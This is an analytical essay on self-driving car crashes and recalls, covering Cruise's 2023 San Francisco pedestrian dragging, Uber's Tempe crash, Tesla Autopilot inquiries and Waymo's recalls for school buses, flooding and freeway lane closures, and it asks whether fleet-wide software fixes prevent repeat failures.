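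Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Cruise agreed when it published the reports, writing that the map error was "not a leading cause". This ranking looks doubtful because, as Exponent describes the rules, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still. The blacked-out passages may contain a further condition that justifies the ranking. Koopman concludes from the map error that mistakes in maps are inevitable and that a car's response to a collision has to remain safe despite them.

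### The minimal risk condition

Cruise used the outermost lane stop to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. This is sensible in many collisions. For example, a robotaxi that stays in its lane after a minor scrape with another car may block an ambulance or cause a second crash.

Before it can move safely, a car must detect what is around and beneath it, and a collision can make that harder. The object may be too close for the sensors, and the impact may have pushed a person somewhere the software cannot track. Koopman argues that no car should move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be underneath.

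Cruise's design did not meet that standard. It treated any small or unidentified object as a possible person, yet allowed the car to drive off by itself after hitting one if the system classified the collision as a side impact. The retired executive whom Luu quotes harshly criticised the industry's faith in pullover manoeuvres, calling them "magic pixie dust".

Koopman suggests the car should have waited for a person to check. Remote staff in Arizona connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it had been moving again for up to three seconds. Waiting several seconds would have given them a chance to look, though the car would have blocked the lane slightly longer. He speculates that public criticism of stalled Cruise cars had made the company reluctant to accept such delays.

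How much a pause would have helped is uncertain because it depends on what the remote staff could see. According to notes from an internal Cruise interview, one remote operator said "You could see and hear the bumps", while another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

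A human driver would have had more information than the robotaxi did. In the final sentence of its report, Exponent states that an alert and attentive human would have known there had been some kind of impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Even without seeing the woman under the car, a driver who felt the impact and remembered that a person had just landed in front would have had enough reason to get out and look.

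### What ended the drag

The car dragged the woman for about seven seconds, reaching a top speed of 7.7 mph. Throughout that time, a wide-angle camera on the car's left side had her feet and lower legs in view. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car therefore had a sensor that could see a trapped person, but its perception software did not use the images to trigger a stop.

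The car stopped because its software mistook the resistance of the pedestrian's body for a broken part. That resistance triggered the traction control, which limits wheel spin, 3.8 seconds after the impact. Over the next two seconds, the software registered a growing mismatch between the rotation of the left rear wheel and that of the others, and put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, a mode meant for malfunctions. According to Luu's notes on Quinn Emanuel's timeline, the software had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor.

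That error probably spared her worse injuries, because Cruise had programmed the car to continue for up to 100 feet, or a full block, in search of a place to stop. The stop took three seconds, although Exponent calls it "immediate". A car braking at 0.7 g from 7.7 mph would stop in about half a second.

### Cruise's account against Koopman's

Cruise attributed the crash to a hit-and-run driver whose Nissan launched the woman into the path of its car, "which unavoidably struck her". Inside the company, chief executive Kyle Vogt called it an "edge case". In notes for a meeting with NHTSA, staff argued that nobcould reasonably expect the Nissan to hit her and send her over its roof into the next lane. When DMV officials asked whether the Cruise car should have anticipated the danger, one Cruise lawyer, writing to a colleague, called the question an "insane hypothetical".

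The timeline supports part of this account. The Nissan's driver hit a woman in plain view without braking, and the Cruise car would not have touched her if the Nissan had not hit her first. No one could have predicted exactly where she would land.

But the car did not need to predict where she would land in order to slow down. Almost two seconds before the collision in the next lane, its software had produced paths consistent with that collision. Slowing down would have been reasonable because the outcome was so hard to predict. The word "unavoidably" also conflicts with Exponent's calculation. It is fair only if it means that this software, having ignored the first collision, was unlikely to respond quickly enough once the woman had landed.

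Cruise's account is weakest on what happened after the robotaxi struck the pedestrian. The car stopped, then its software made it move again, and the Nissan's driver had no part in that.

Koopman accepts that the Nissan's driver behaved badly, but argues that a robotaxi must respond reasonably to dangers other people create. He says the car could have slowed for the woman in the crosswalk, treated the Nissan's approach as a warning, braked as soon as she landed, or stayed still after hitting her.

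Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. Braking the moment she landed would have required the car to respond with no processing time. Slowing when the Nissan hit her would have required only gentle braking and information the car already had. The case for staying still is the strongest, because that did not require fast reactions, and even Exponent, which was working for Cruise, agreed that an attentive person would have done so.

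Koopman also argues that Cruise had removed its onboard safety operators too early. An operator could have prevented the dragging, and might have stopped the car before it hit the pedestrian. That depends on the operator paying attention, which Uber's operator in Tempe was not doing. But even an operator who missed everything before the impact would probably have felt the car run over something.

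### What Cruise disclosed, and what followed

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that staff played, or tried to play, the full video to regulators that day, but did not mention the dragging and said nothing when a poor internet connection interrupted the video. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Cruise told journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, and kept saying this after its leaders knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Smith argues that Cruise did mislead the public, and at some point began doing so intentionally.

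The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, partly because of the missing information. Vogt and other senior managers left, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff. Fortune (2024) reported in January that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Cruise. The company also faced a possible $1.5 million fine over the alleged cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000 instead. General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

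### The recall

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles (NHTSA recall 23E-086). The defect, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), was that the collision detection system could make a car pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed where it was. This could happen when the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

Cruise estimated from its past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven just over five million miles when the first one happened, which does not disprove the estimate but gives little support to the more optimistic end of the range.

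Cruise's remedy was to update the software of the collision detection system. It stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. Like Uber's test of its revised software on the Tempe data, this shows that the company had corrected the behaviour in a crash it already knew about. The recall report does not explain whether an updated car could still drive off after hitting a possible pedestrian in a different position.

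The defect stated in the recall also did not include the software's earlier failures. The software did not account for a likely collision in the next lane, lost track of the woman, and took half a second to command braking. An update that fixed only the stated defect would have prevented the dragging but not the initial impact.

On 16 October 2023, NHTSA opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were taking appropriate care around pedestrians. It analysed 2,759 reports, of which Cruise identified 1,113 as involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those were collisions, and three caused an injury. NHTSA found that in all five collisions the car had taken avoiding action but could not prevent the impact.

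That finding counts somewhat in Cruise's favour, but it doesn't settle whether the cars reacted early enough. On 2 October, the car began avoiding action a quarter of a second before the impact. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise's software was no longer operating on public roads. It published no conclusion on whether the cars had driven cautiously enough before they hit someone.

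## Were these situations rare, or only missing from the design?

Kyle Vogt called the San Francisco crash an "edge case", meaning something that almost never happens. Engineers also use the term for situations that seldom appear in their training or test data, and for situations that their design does not cover. Heavy snow is rare in Tempe and would have been rare in Uber's test data, but Uber had provided for it by barring tests in heavy snow. People often cross the road away from a crosswalk, but Uber's software had no goal for that.

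If a situation is rare only in the data, a company can collect or simulate more examples. If the design doesn't cover the situation, more driving won't help until someone decides what the car should do. The gap is less dangerous only when the situation is rare on the road.

| Situation | Rare on the road? | Rare in training or test data? | Missing from the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk at night (Tempe) | No | Unknown in training; test operators met such crossings occasionally | Yes, no crossing goal |
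| Truck crossing the road (Williston, Delray Beach) | No, where roads have cross traffic | Yes at Williston, unknown at Delray Beach | Yes, automatic braking did not cover crossing traffic |
| Emergency vehicle stopped in a lane | On one trip, yes; across a large fleet, no | Unknown | Partly, since the manual warned that the car might not brake |
| Pedestrian thrown into the lane by another car (San Francisco) | As a whole, yes; its parts, no | Unknown | Yes, the software ignored collisions between other road users |

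### Crossing a dark road

In 2016, 5,987 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in the United States. According to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2018), 72 percent of these deaths happened away from intersections and 75 percent happened in the dark. NHTSA doesn't give the number that fit both descriptions, but the two shares add up to 147 percent, so at least 47 percent of the deaths, or about 2,800, must have. Arizona had 2.74 pedestrian deaths per 100,000 residents, the fifth-highest rate of any state.

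NHTSA published those figures in March 2018, the month Elaine Herzberg died, and the pattern has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) covers 7,080 deaths in 2024, 73 percent of them away from intersections and 76 percent in the dark.

These figures count pedestrian deaths, including those of people who were walking along a road or standing in it. They can't show how many people cross a particular street at night, but they do show where pedestrians die, which a designer needs to know when deciding which situations to cover first.

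Uber's own test operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing midblock (between junctions). But in the 37 crashes and other incidents that Uber's test cars had while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, no test car hit a pedestrian. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. A team that ranked dangers by this record alone would have put rear-end collisions first.

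### Crossing trucks and stopped emergency vehicles

To judge whether the situations in the Tesla crashes were rare, we would need to know how often cars meet crossing trucks or stopped emergency vehicles. Crash statistics don't show this because they leave out encounters that ended safely. Local evidence gives a partial answer for trucks. The guards estimated that 100 large vehicles a day used the farm entrance in Delray Beach, which would be about 36,500 a year at that one entrance.

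A driver is less likely to meet a fire truck parked across a lane on any one trip. But police stops and breakdowns are common on highways, and a manufacturer with two million cars on the road must expect some of those cars to come up behind a stopped vehicle. This judgement is based on general experience rather than a national count, so it is less certain than the one about pedestrians.

Engineers knew about both situations, as the 2011 industry tests with crossing vehicles and the warnings in Tesla's manual show. There were technical reasons for leaving these gaps. The manufacturer still had to decide whether to sell a system with them and where to let it run, and calling the result an edge case makes that decision look like bad luck.

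### A rare sequence made of common parts

NHTSA's pedestrian figures don't separate out people hit by a second vehicle. The closest figure is the 731 pedestrians killed in multi-vehicle crashes in 2024, about 10 percent of pedestrian deaths. Some of them were hit by a car that had just collided with another car, so second impacts probably account for fewer deaths.

Counting only hit-and-run crashes narrows the comparison further. About 24 percent of the pedestrians who died in 2024 were in hit-and-run crashes, and 8 percent of that group were in crashes with more than one vehicle. That is roughly 136 deaths, or one every two to three days nationwide. Only some of these crashes would have resembled the one in San Francisco, and the estimate leaves out pedestrians who survived, as the woman there did.

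The full sequence was rare, but its parts were not. Pedestrians cross against signals, and drivers fail to brake for them. NHTSA's definition of a pedestrian includes a person lying down. In its investigation of Cruise, NHTSA also found two public reports of the company's cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks, so the car's behaviour in the first few seconds was not unique to this crash.

Almost any crash becomes rare if it is described in enough detail. People often cross roads at night, but very few have pushed a bicycle in front of an automated Volvo while its operator was looking down. The most useful description for a designer is the broadest one that covers only situations where the car should respond in the same way. For the San Francisco crash, that could be "a person has landed in front of the car" or "the car has hit something that may be a person".

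In its recall report, Cruise described the defect in these broader terms and did not mention a second driver as a condition, yet it also called the crash "this singular incident".

### "Extremely rare" and "insane hypothetical"

On the afternoon of 3 October, the day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, refused to do so, according to Luu's notes. Koopman, citing Quinn Emanuel's report, writes that Vogt justified the decision by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and weighing it against the company's overall driving and safety records. Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) gives a similar account.

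Cruise did not estimate how rare the event was until 26 October, three days after it finished reviewing its past driving and simulations. It put the rate at one serious collision every 10 million to 100 million miles. How often such a collision would occur depends on the size of the fleet. If the 950 recalled cars had each driven 100 miles a day, they would have covered 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years.

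Vogt may have been right that the circumstances were unusual. But whether to keep the cars running depended on how likely they were to drag someone again, and on 3 October nobody at Cruise could have reliably estimated that.

Earlier the same day, Vogt had suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, and thought the result might be "quite powerful". The simulation would have tested how the software handled a pedestrian standing in plain view in its own lane, but not the situation the car had just handled badly.

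Others at Cruise dismissed the wider question more strongly. Besides the lawyer's "insane hypothetical" remark, staff described tracking a pedestrian through that kind of impact as "unrealistic". Carrier Management (2024) summarises Exponent's report as finding that the car could not have predicted the accident. But as Koopman points out, Exponent also listed as a contributing factor the car's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane. The findings are compatible if "could not" refers to the software as Cruise had built it. Neither supports the view that the question was absurd.

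Koopman argues that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not override "methodical safety engineering practices" in deciding which dangers to design for. In a hazard analysis, engineers start from a possible harm, such as driving over a person, and work back to the conditions that could lead to it, even if no single scenario seems likely. Koopman notes that the woman could also have ended up in front of the Cruise car if she had seen the Nissan coming and run back towards the pavement. A cyclist could also fall there, or a pedestrian could trip. A team that judges each scenario separately may dismiss them all as far-fetched, even though they lead to the same danger.

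### Can a specification cover every combination?

Developers can reply that no specification could list everything that might happen on a road. If ten features of a scene, such as the light, the weather and a pedestrian's position, each had only five possible values, there would be almost 9.8 million combinations. Engineers have limited time, so they should prioritize the situations that cause the most harm, judged by how often they occur and how badly people get hurt.

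Cruise made only part of this argument, the part about frequency, when it announced the recall. In a statement published by Autonomous Vehicle International, the company cited its mileage estimate and said it was working to make such events "even rarer".

The first part of the reply is correct, but it applies only to listing stories, not to hazard analysis. A rule such as "do not move after a collision until you know that nobody is under the car" covers thousands of combinations without naming any of them. Broad rules do have drawbacks. A car that slowed for every pedestrian at risk in a neighbouring lane would slow often in a busy city, and one that waited after every bump would sometimes block traffic. Someone has to weigh those drawbacks against the harm avoided, taking into account how often each occurs.

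Setting priorities by frequency and severity is also sensible, but it doesn't excuse the gap in Uber's design, because a pedestrian crossing in the dark would rank near the top of any list built on both measures. Pedestrian crashes are unusually severe. From NHTSA's figures for 2024, about 10 pedestrians were injured for each one killed, compared with about 73 injuries per death among other road users.

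The reply is more persuasive for the first impact in San Francisco, because it is hard to predict how a body will move after a car hits it, and the situation is rare. It is much weaker for the dragging, where the possible injury was severe and the simplest precaution was to wait several seconds for remote staff to look.

### Is "perception failure" the right name?

In several of these crashes, the car had detected what was in front of it, although the phrase "perception failures" suggests otherwise. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the Cruise car accurately tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before the two collided. In Tempe, the trouble began with how the system classified what it had detected.

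The name "perception failure" fits better if "perception" includes classification, tracking and path prediction. It still leaves out the rules that decided how the car acted on the results, and the people or systems meant to catch mistakes.

| Crash | What the car detected | Link that failed | Safeguard missing behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact | Classification, tracking history and path prediction | Attentive operator; Volvo's AEB; prompt hard braking |
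| Williston | No sign that it detected the truck | Detection and classification | AEB for crossing traffic; effective checks on the driver; limits on where Autopilot could run |
| Delray Beach | The truck, but not consistently | Detection and tracking; camera and radar never agreed | AEB for crossing traffic; limits on where Autopilot could run |
| Culver City | A stationary object, 0.49 seconds before impact | Detection, which came too late | AEB that activated; effective checks on the driver |
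| San Francisco, first impact | The pedestrian, until after the Nissan hit her | Prediction of the first collision, then tracking | Slowing for danger in the next lane; an operator on board |
| San Francisco, dragging | Her legs, briefly | Classification and the estimated point of impact | A rule to stay still until someone had checked |

The last column shows why an investigator can describe a crash without making perception its main cause. In Tempe, the NTSB asked what should have caught the software's error, while an engineer who asks why the error occurred will point to the lost tracking history. Both explanations are true, and fixing either problem might have saved Herzberg.

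Koopman criticises the industry for arguing that automated vehicles are safe because they have better sensors and faster reactions than humans. In his view these provide only "the possibility of safety", because the software must still classify and track what the sensors detect. He applies the term "functional insufficiency" to the Cruise crash because, when there is no known fault, investigators must also consider what the design left out.

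### How much would better sensing have prevented?

If Uber's later test of its revised software on the crash data is right, the original sensors in the Tempe crash collected enough information to save Herzberg. A camera that worked better in the dark might still have given the software an earlier chance to recognise her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, she became visible in the driving system's forward camera only about two seconds before impact, and every label the software gave her after the first came from lidar.

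Cruise's recall supports the same conclusion, because it changed the software and not the sensors. Better coverage close to the bumper might have placed the woman correctly in front of the car, but the side camera was already capturing her legs. For the first impact, the car already had the path predictions it needed.

Better sensing could have helped the Teslas more. Earlier and more reliable detection of stopped vehicles could have prevented many of the crashes at emergency scenes, since Autopilot was already meant to slow for vehicles ahead. NHTSA did not publish what the cameras and radars registered, so it is unknown how much of that improvement would have had to come from the sensors. A clearer image alone would not have prevented the crashes with crossing trucks, because Tesla had not designed the automatic braking to respond to crossing traffic.

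## Does correcting one failure prevent the next?

Supporters of automated driving argue that a fleet can improve in a way human drivers cannot, because each failure, once found, is fixed for every car. A robotaxi company that learns from a near miss can update every car it owns within days, whereas a person who learns from one improves only their own driving.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the best test of this claim because it runs thousands of cars on closely related software. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* covers a June 2026 recall, and Waymo filed two more that November. In such a recall, Waymo reports a safety defect to NHTSA and corrects the software remotely, sometimes before filing the report.

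### Why robotaxis drove past stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a stopped school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, is extended. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in response to media reports about a driverless Waymo in Atlanta. NHTSA wrote in a later letter to the company that the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, turned left around it and drove past the stop arm on the other side.

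Atlanta's public schools reported six such cases between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, had counted 19 since the start of the school year when it wrote to Waymo on 20 November. In one of the Austin cases, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

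Waymo explained the behaviour in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

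By this account, the cars detected the bus, since they were already stopped or stopping for it. The error began in prediction, and a decision rule that put courtesy to the bus above the duty to wait turned it into a traffic violation. The rule was older than the August release and, according to Waymo, had not caused this behaviour before. The rule still worked as it always had, but a change in another part of the software had altered its input.

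A developer can guard against this by testing each new release in situations that earlier releases handled correctly. Waymo did not say in the filing whether its tests of the August release included a car waiting for a stopped school bus.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize staying stopped for school buses. It filed the recall on 10 December, linking 12 police citations to the defect and reporting no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed the updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers" (quoted in KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

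### After the update

Waymo's explanation cannot cover every incident. The first case in Atlanta was in May 2025, three months before the August release. In CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), Austin's school district said Waymo had received its 20th citation there by 1 December. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, so at least eight had another cause or one the company had not yet established.

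The 20th citation came two weeks after the last car received the update. The district had already complained of at least five violations after an earlier assurance that the problem was fixed. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". It asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off students, and Waymo refused.

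The district had documented 23 incidents by 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation (Education Week, 2026). The update appears to have helped but not solved the problem. Austin recorded 19 incidents in roughly 13 weeks of school up to 20 November, or about 1.5 a week, and four more in the next six or so weeks of school, or about 0.7 a week. The rate appears to have fallen by about half, although the numbers are small and neither side has published how many stopped buses the cars met.

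One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo approaching a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The bus had stopped on the opposite side of the undivided road to pick up students. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then drove past the bus. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

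The November update could not have prevented this. The car did not move off to clear the bus's path, so the corrected rule may have worked as intended. But the software could not interpret the scene without help, and the assistant gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the assistant gave that answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which somewhat supports Peña's comparison with human drivers, though one scene is not enough to estimate how often human drivers or automated cars make this mistake.

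On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents compiled from press reports. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

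The update may still have made a difference. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. Most of the incidents could therefore have happened after the update even if it lowered their rate.

The public counts are also hard to reconcile. Austin and Atlanta together had reported 25 incidents by 20 November 2025. If NHTSA counted all of them as earlier cases, at least 26 more must have followed, yet Austin had added only four by late January. The rest may have happened soon afterwards or in other cities, or NHTSA may have counted differently.

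Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, a period that includes several months of school as well as the summer break. Austin alone had recorded 20 citations in the previous autumn before the winter holidays, so if Waymo's claim is correct, later changes may have succeeded where the first update fell short. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it, so some violations may have gone uncited.

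### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, on a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

WFTV's *Software flaw causes Waymo vehicles to misidentify floodwater as road* (2026) instead attributed the recall to trouble telling floodwater from asphalt. That contradicts Waymo's account of San Antonio, in which the software recognised a possible flood but responded too weakly. Perception may still have contributed, since sensors that detect the water's surface may not show how deep it is.

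The recall covered 3,791 cars and software going back to March 2022, so the weakness was already about four years old. At the end of 2025, Waymo had been preparing to expand to several cities, including San Antonio, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The software had the same weakness in older markets, but it had not led to a recall there. A new city's different storms, drains and roads can expose such a weakness even if the software has not changed.

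Waymo first limited where and when its cars drove. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at higher risk of flooding. This interim remedy did not change how the cars detected water or what they did when they reached it. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) noted that the permanent remedy was still under development.

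Restrictions like these work only if the company can predict where the water will be. Later in May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the local newspaper, was in a Waymo that got stuck three times, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

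The car first got stuck in a flooded church car park, which it had entered while trying to pull over for safety. A remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stopped for five to ten minutes. Finally, it reached a flooded underpass. Traffic was moving more easily in the left lane, but the car took the right lane, which held more water, and got stuck again.

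Waymo described the storm as unpredicted and said that weather alerts were only one of the inputs it used. It did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. A weather forecast would not help in such a flood, so the car would have to recognise the danger itself.

Waymo's definition of the defect also left out part of the danger, because the filing concerned roads with higher speed limits and car parks can flood too. As with the Cruise car in San Francisco, a manoeuvre meant to make the car safer left it in a more dangerous situation.

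Waymo suspended its Atlanta service after the storm. It paused service in Georgia and Texas that month, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Such pauses protect people, but they don't show that the cars can now handle floods.

### Closed freeway lanes

In November 2025, Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides. Around that time, its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called one of the school bus incidents an "edge case" and said that on freeways "the edge cases are different" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Within six months, Waymo's cars were driving into freeway construction zones.

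The timeline below combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended in July, with later news reports. KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) covers the return to freeways. The count of incidents in October and November comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car site's summary of a later filing.

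| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has introduced operational measures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software in every affected car |
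| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways, with a wider return reported in late July |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, with no remedy yet |

Waymo made two attempts to correct the problem. The first mainly addressed failures like those in Phoenix, where cars had missed signs for planned closures. In the Bay Area, the cars instead entered closed lanes from the adjacent lane. Waymo gave two causes for this, failing to recognise the construction zone and avoiding another freeway hazard that the software wrongly treated as more important. Better information about planned closures might have helped with the first cause but would not have corrected the second.

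Unlike the interim flood limits, the June remedy addressed both what the car perceived and how it responded. It improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car whenever the software detected that it might be in one. It also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The patrol was conducting a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them. California's DMV called the fleet an "imminent hazard to public safety", noting that the incursions had resumed after Waymo's corrective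 actions. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market.

The traffic break may be another example of a fix that was too narrow. Waymo had improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, the improvement applies only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. If the software did not detect a possible construction zone on Interstate 280, the improvement would not have applied. Waymo has not published the cause, so this is an inference.

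Lane closures are routine on freeways, and 13 closed-lane incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn are hard to dismiss as a run of odd cases. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributed the latest incidents to "unusual circumstances". The company had also expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), and more driving brings more unusual circumstances.

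The second recall Waymo filed on 19 November concerned officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies describes a crash on 8 May 2026 in which a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November.

The crash resembles those in Tempe and San Francisco, where the software also lost information it had already acquired. The Waymo appears to have stopped applying an instruction when the person who gave it went out of view. Three companies made similar mistakes years apart, which points to a limit on fleet learning, because competitors do not automatically learn from an update to one company's cars.

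### Avride and Tesla

Avride, a smaller robotaxi company, issued a recall in August 2026 after NHTSA began investigating 16 of its crashes. Too little time has passed to judge whether the remedy works.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, a Level 2 system despite its name, after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In each crash, sun glare, fog or airborne dust, all well-known hazards, had reduced visibility. The agency escalated the inquiry in March 2026 and does not appear to have announced a result since.

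A software update can help a car recognise that glare has degraded its camera's view, so that it slows down or hands control to the driver sooner, but it can't recover detail that the glare has washed out. Tesla has millions of cars on the road, many of which meet a low sun every day, so a lack of exposure to glare doesn't plausibly explain the failures. A manufacturer can learn about a weakness from its fleet only if the cars record the failures, and NHTSA found in its Autopilot investigation that Tesla's cars do not report every crash.

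### Fixes that appear to have held

Waymo's earlier recalls provide better evidence for fleet learning. Between 2022 and the end of 2024, its cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at low speed, injuring nobody. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* mentions at least seven crashes, while Santa Monica Daily Press' *waymo recalls 1200 self driving cars following minor collisions* reports that the company acknowledged 16. Waymo released new software in November 2024, installed it in every affected car by late December, and formally recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025.

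Waymo's fix for collisions with gates and chains seems to have worked. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and other unexpected behaviour, and closed it after Waymo's updates. None of the company's later recalls concerned gates or chains. Robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA, so the agency would probably have learned of a new series of these collisions.

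Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) describes two other recalls, one for a problem with how the cars detected and responded to poles and similar permanent objects, and one for a possible error in predicting how a towed vehicle would move. Waymo has not recalled its cars for either problem again. This is weaker evidence that the fixes worked than NHTSA's closed investigation, because a car may meet an awkwardly towed truck so seldom that a faulty fix could go unnoticed.

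The obstacle recalls also show that a successful correction can be narrow. Waymo dealt with poles in one recall and with gates and chains in another, although all three are fixed or nearly fixed objects. Each remedy may have worked for the objects it covered without making the software better at avoiding thin obstacles in general.

The successful fixes involved obstacles that nearly always call for the same response, like a chain across the road, which the car should avoid hitting. Near a school bus or a freeway lane closure, the software has to weigh several things at once, such as a signal, a traffic law, a vehicle behind the car and perhaps a human instruction. Correcting how it ranks two of them leaves the other combinations untested. With only eight recalls to compare, this pattern may be a coincidence, but it fits the causes Waymo has reported.

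The part of the claim about speed is well supported. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days for the school bus recall, and every affected car in about two weeks for the June freeway recall. A regulator could not retrain the five other drivers who passed the bus in Austin as quickly. The overall trend may be favourable too. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports a newspaper analysis of federal data that found Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

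But shared software also spreads a mistake to every car before anyone has corrected it. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Unlike human drivers, cars running the same software are likely to misread a row of cones in the same way, so one fault can cause a series of incidents within hours.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, Koopman blames the company's process. He argues that Waymo relied on quick fixes to keep operating after problems with school buses, floods and construction zones, and that further incidents followed each time. He notes that each recall came after prominent news coverage, but accepts that this does not prove the coverage caused it. He thinks temporary restrictions are hard to make work because a company cannot track every road hazard in real time.

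Koopman's criticism fits the April freeway measures best, since seven cars entered closed lanes a month later. It fits the flood case less well, because Waymo decided on that recall four days after the San Antonio incident, the filing lists no earlier event, and the Atlanta failure followed the recall rather than prompting it. Events since June have made the problem look deeper than he suggested, because the freeway incidents returned even after that month's remedy, a full software update that Waymo introduced after weeks of analysis.

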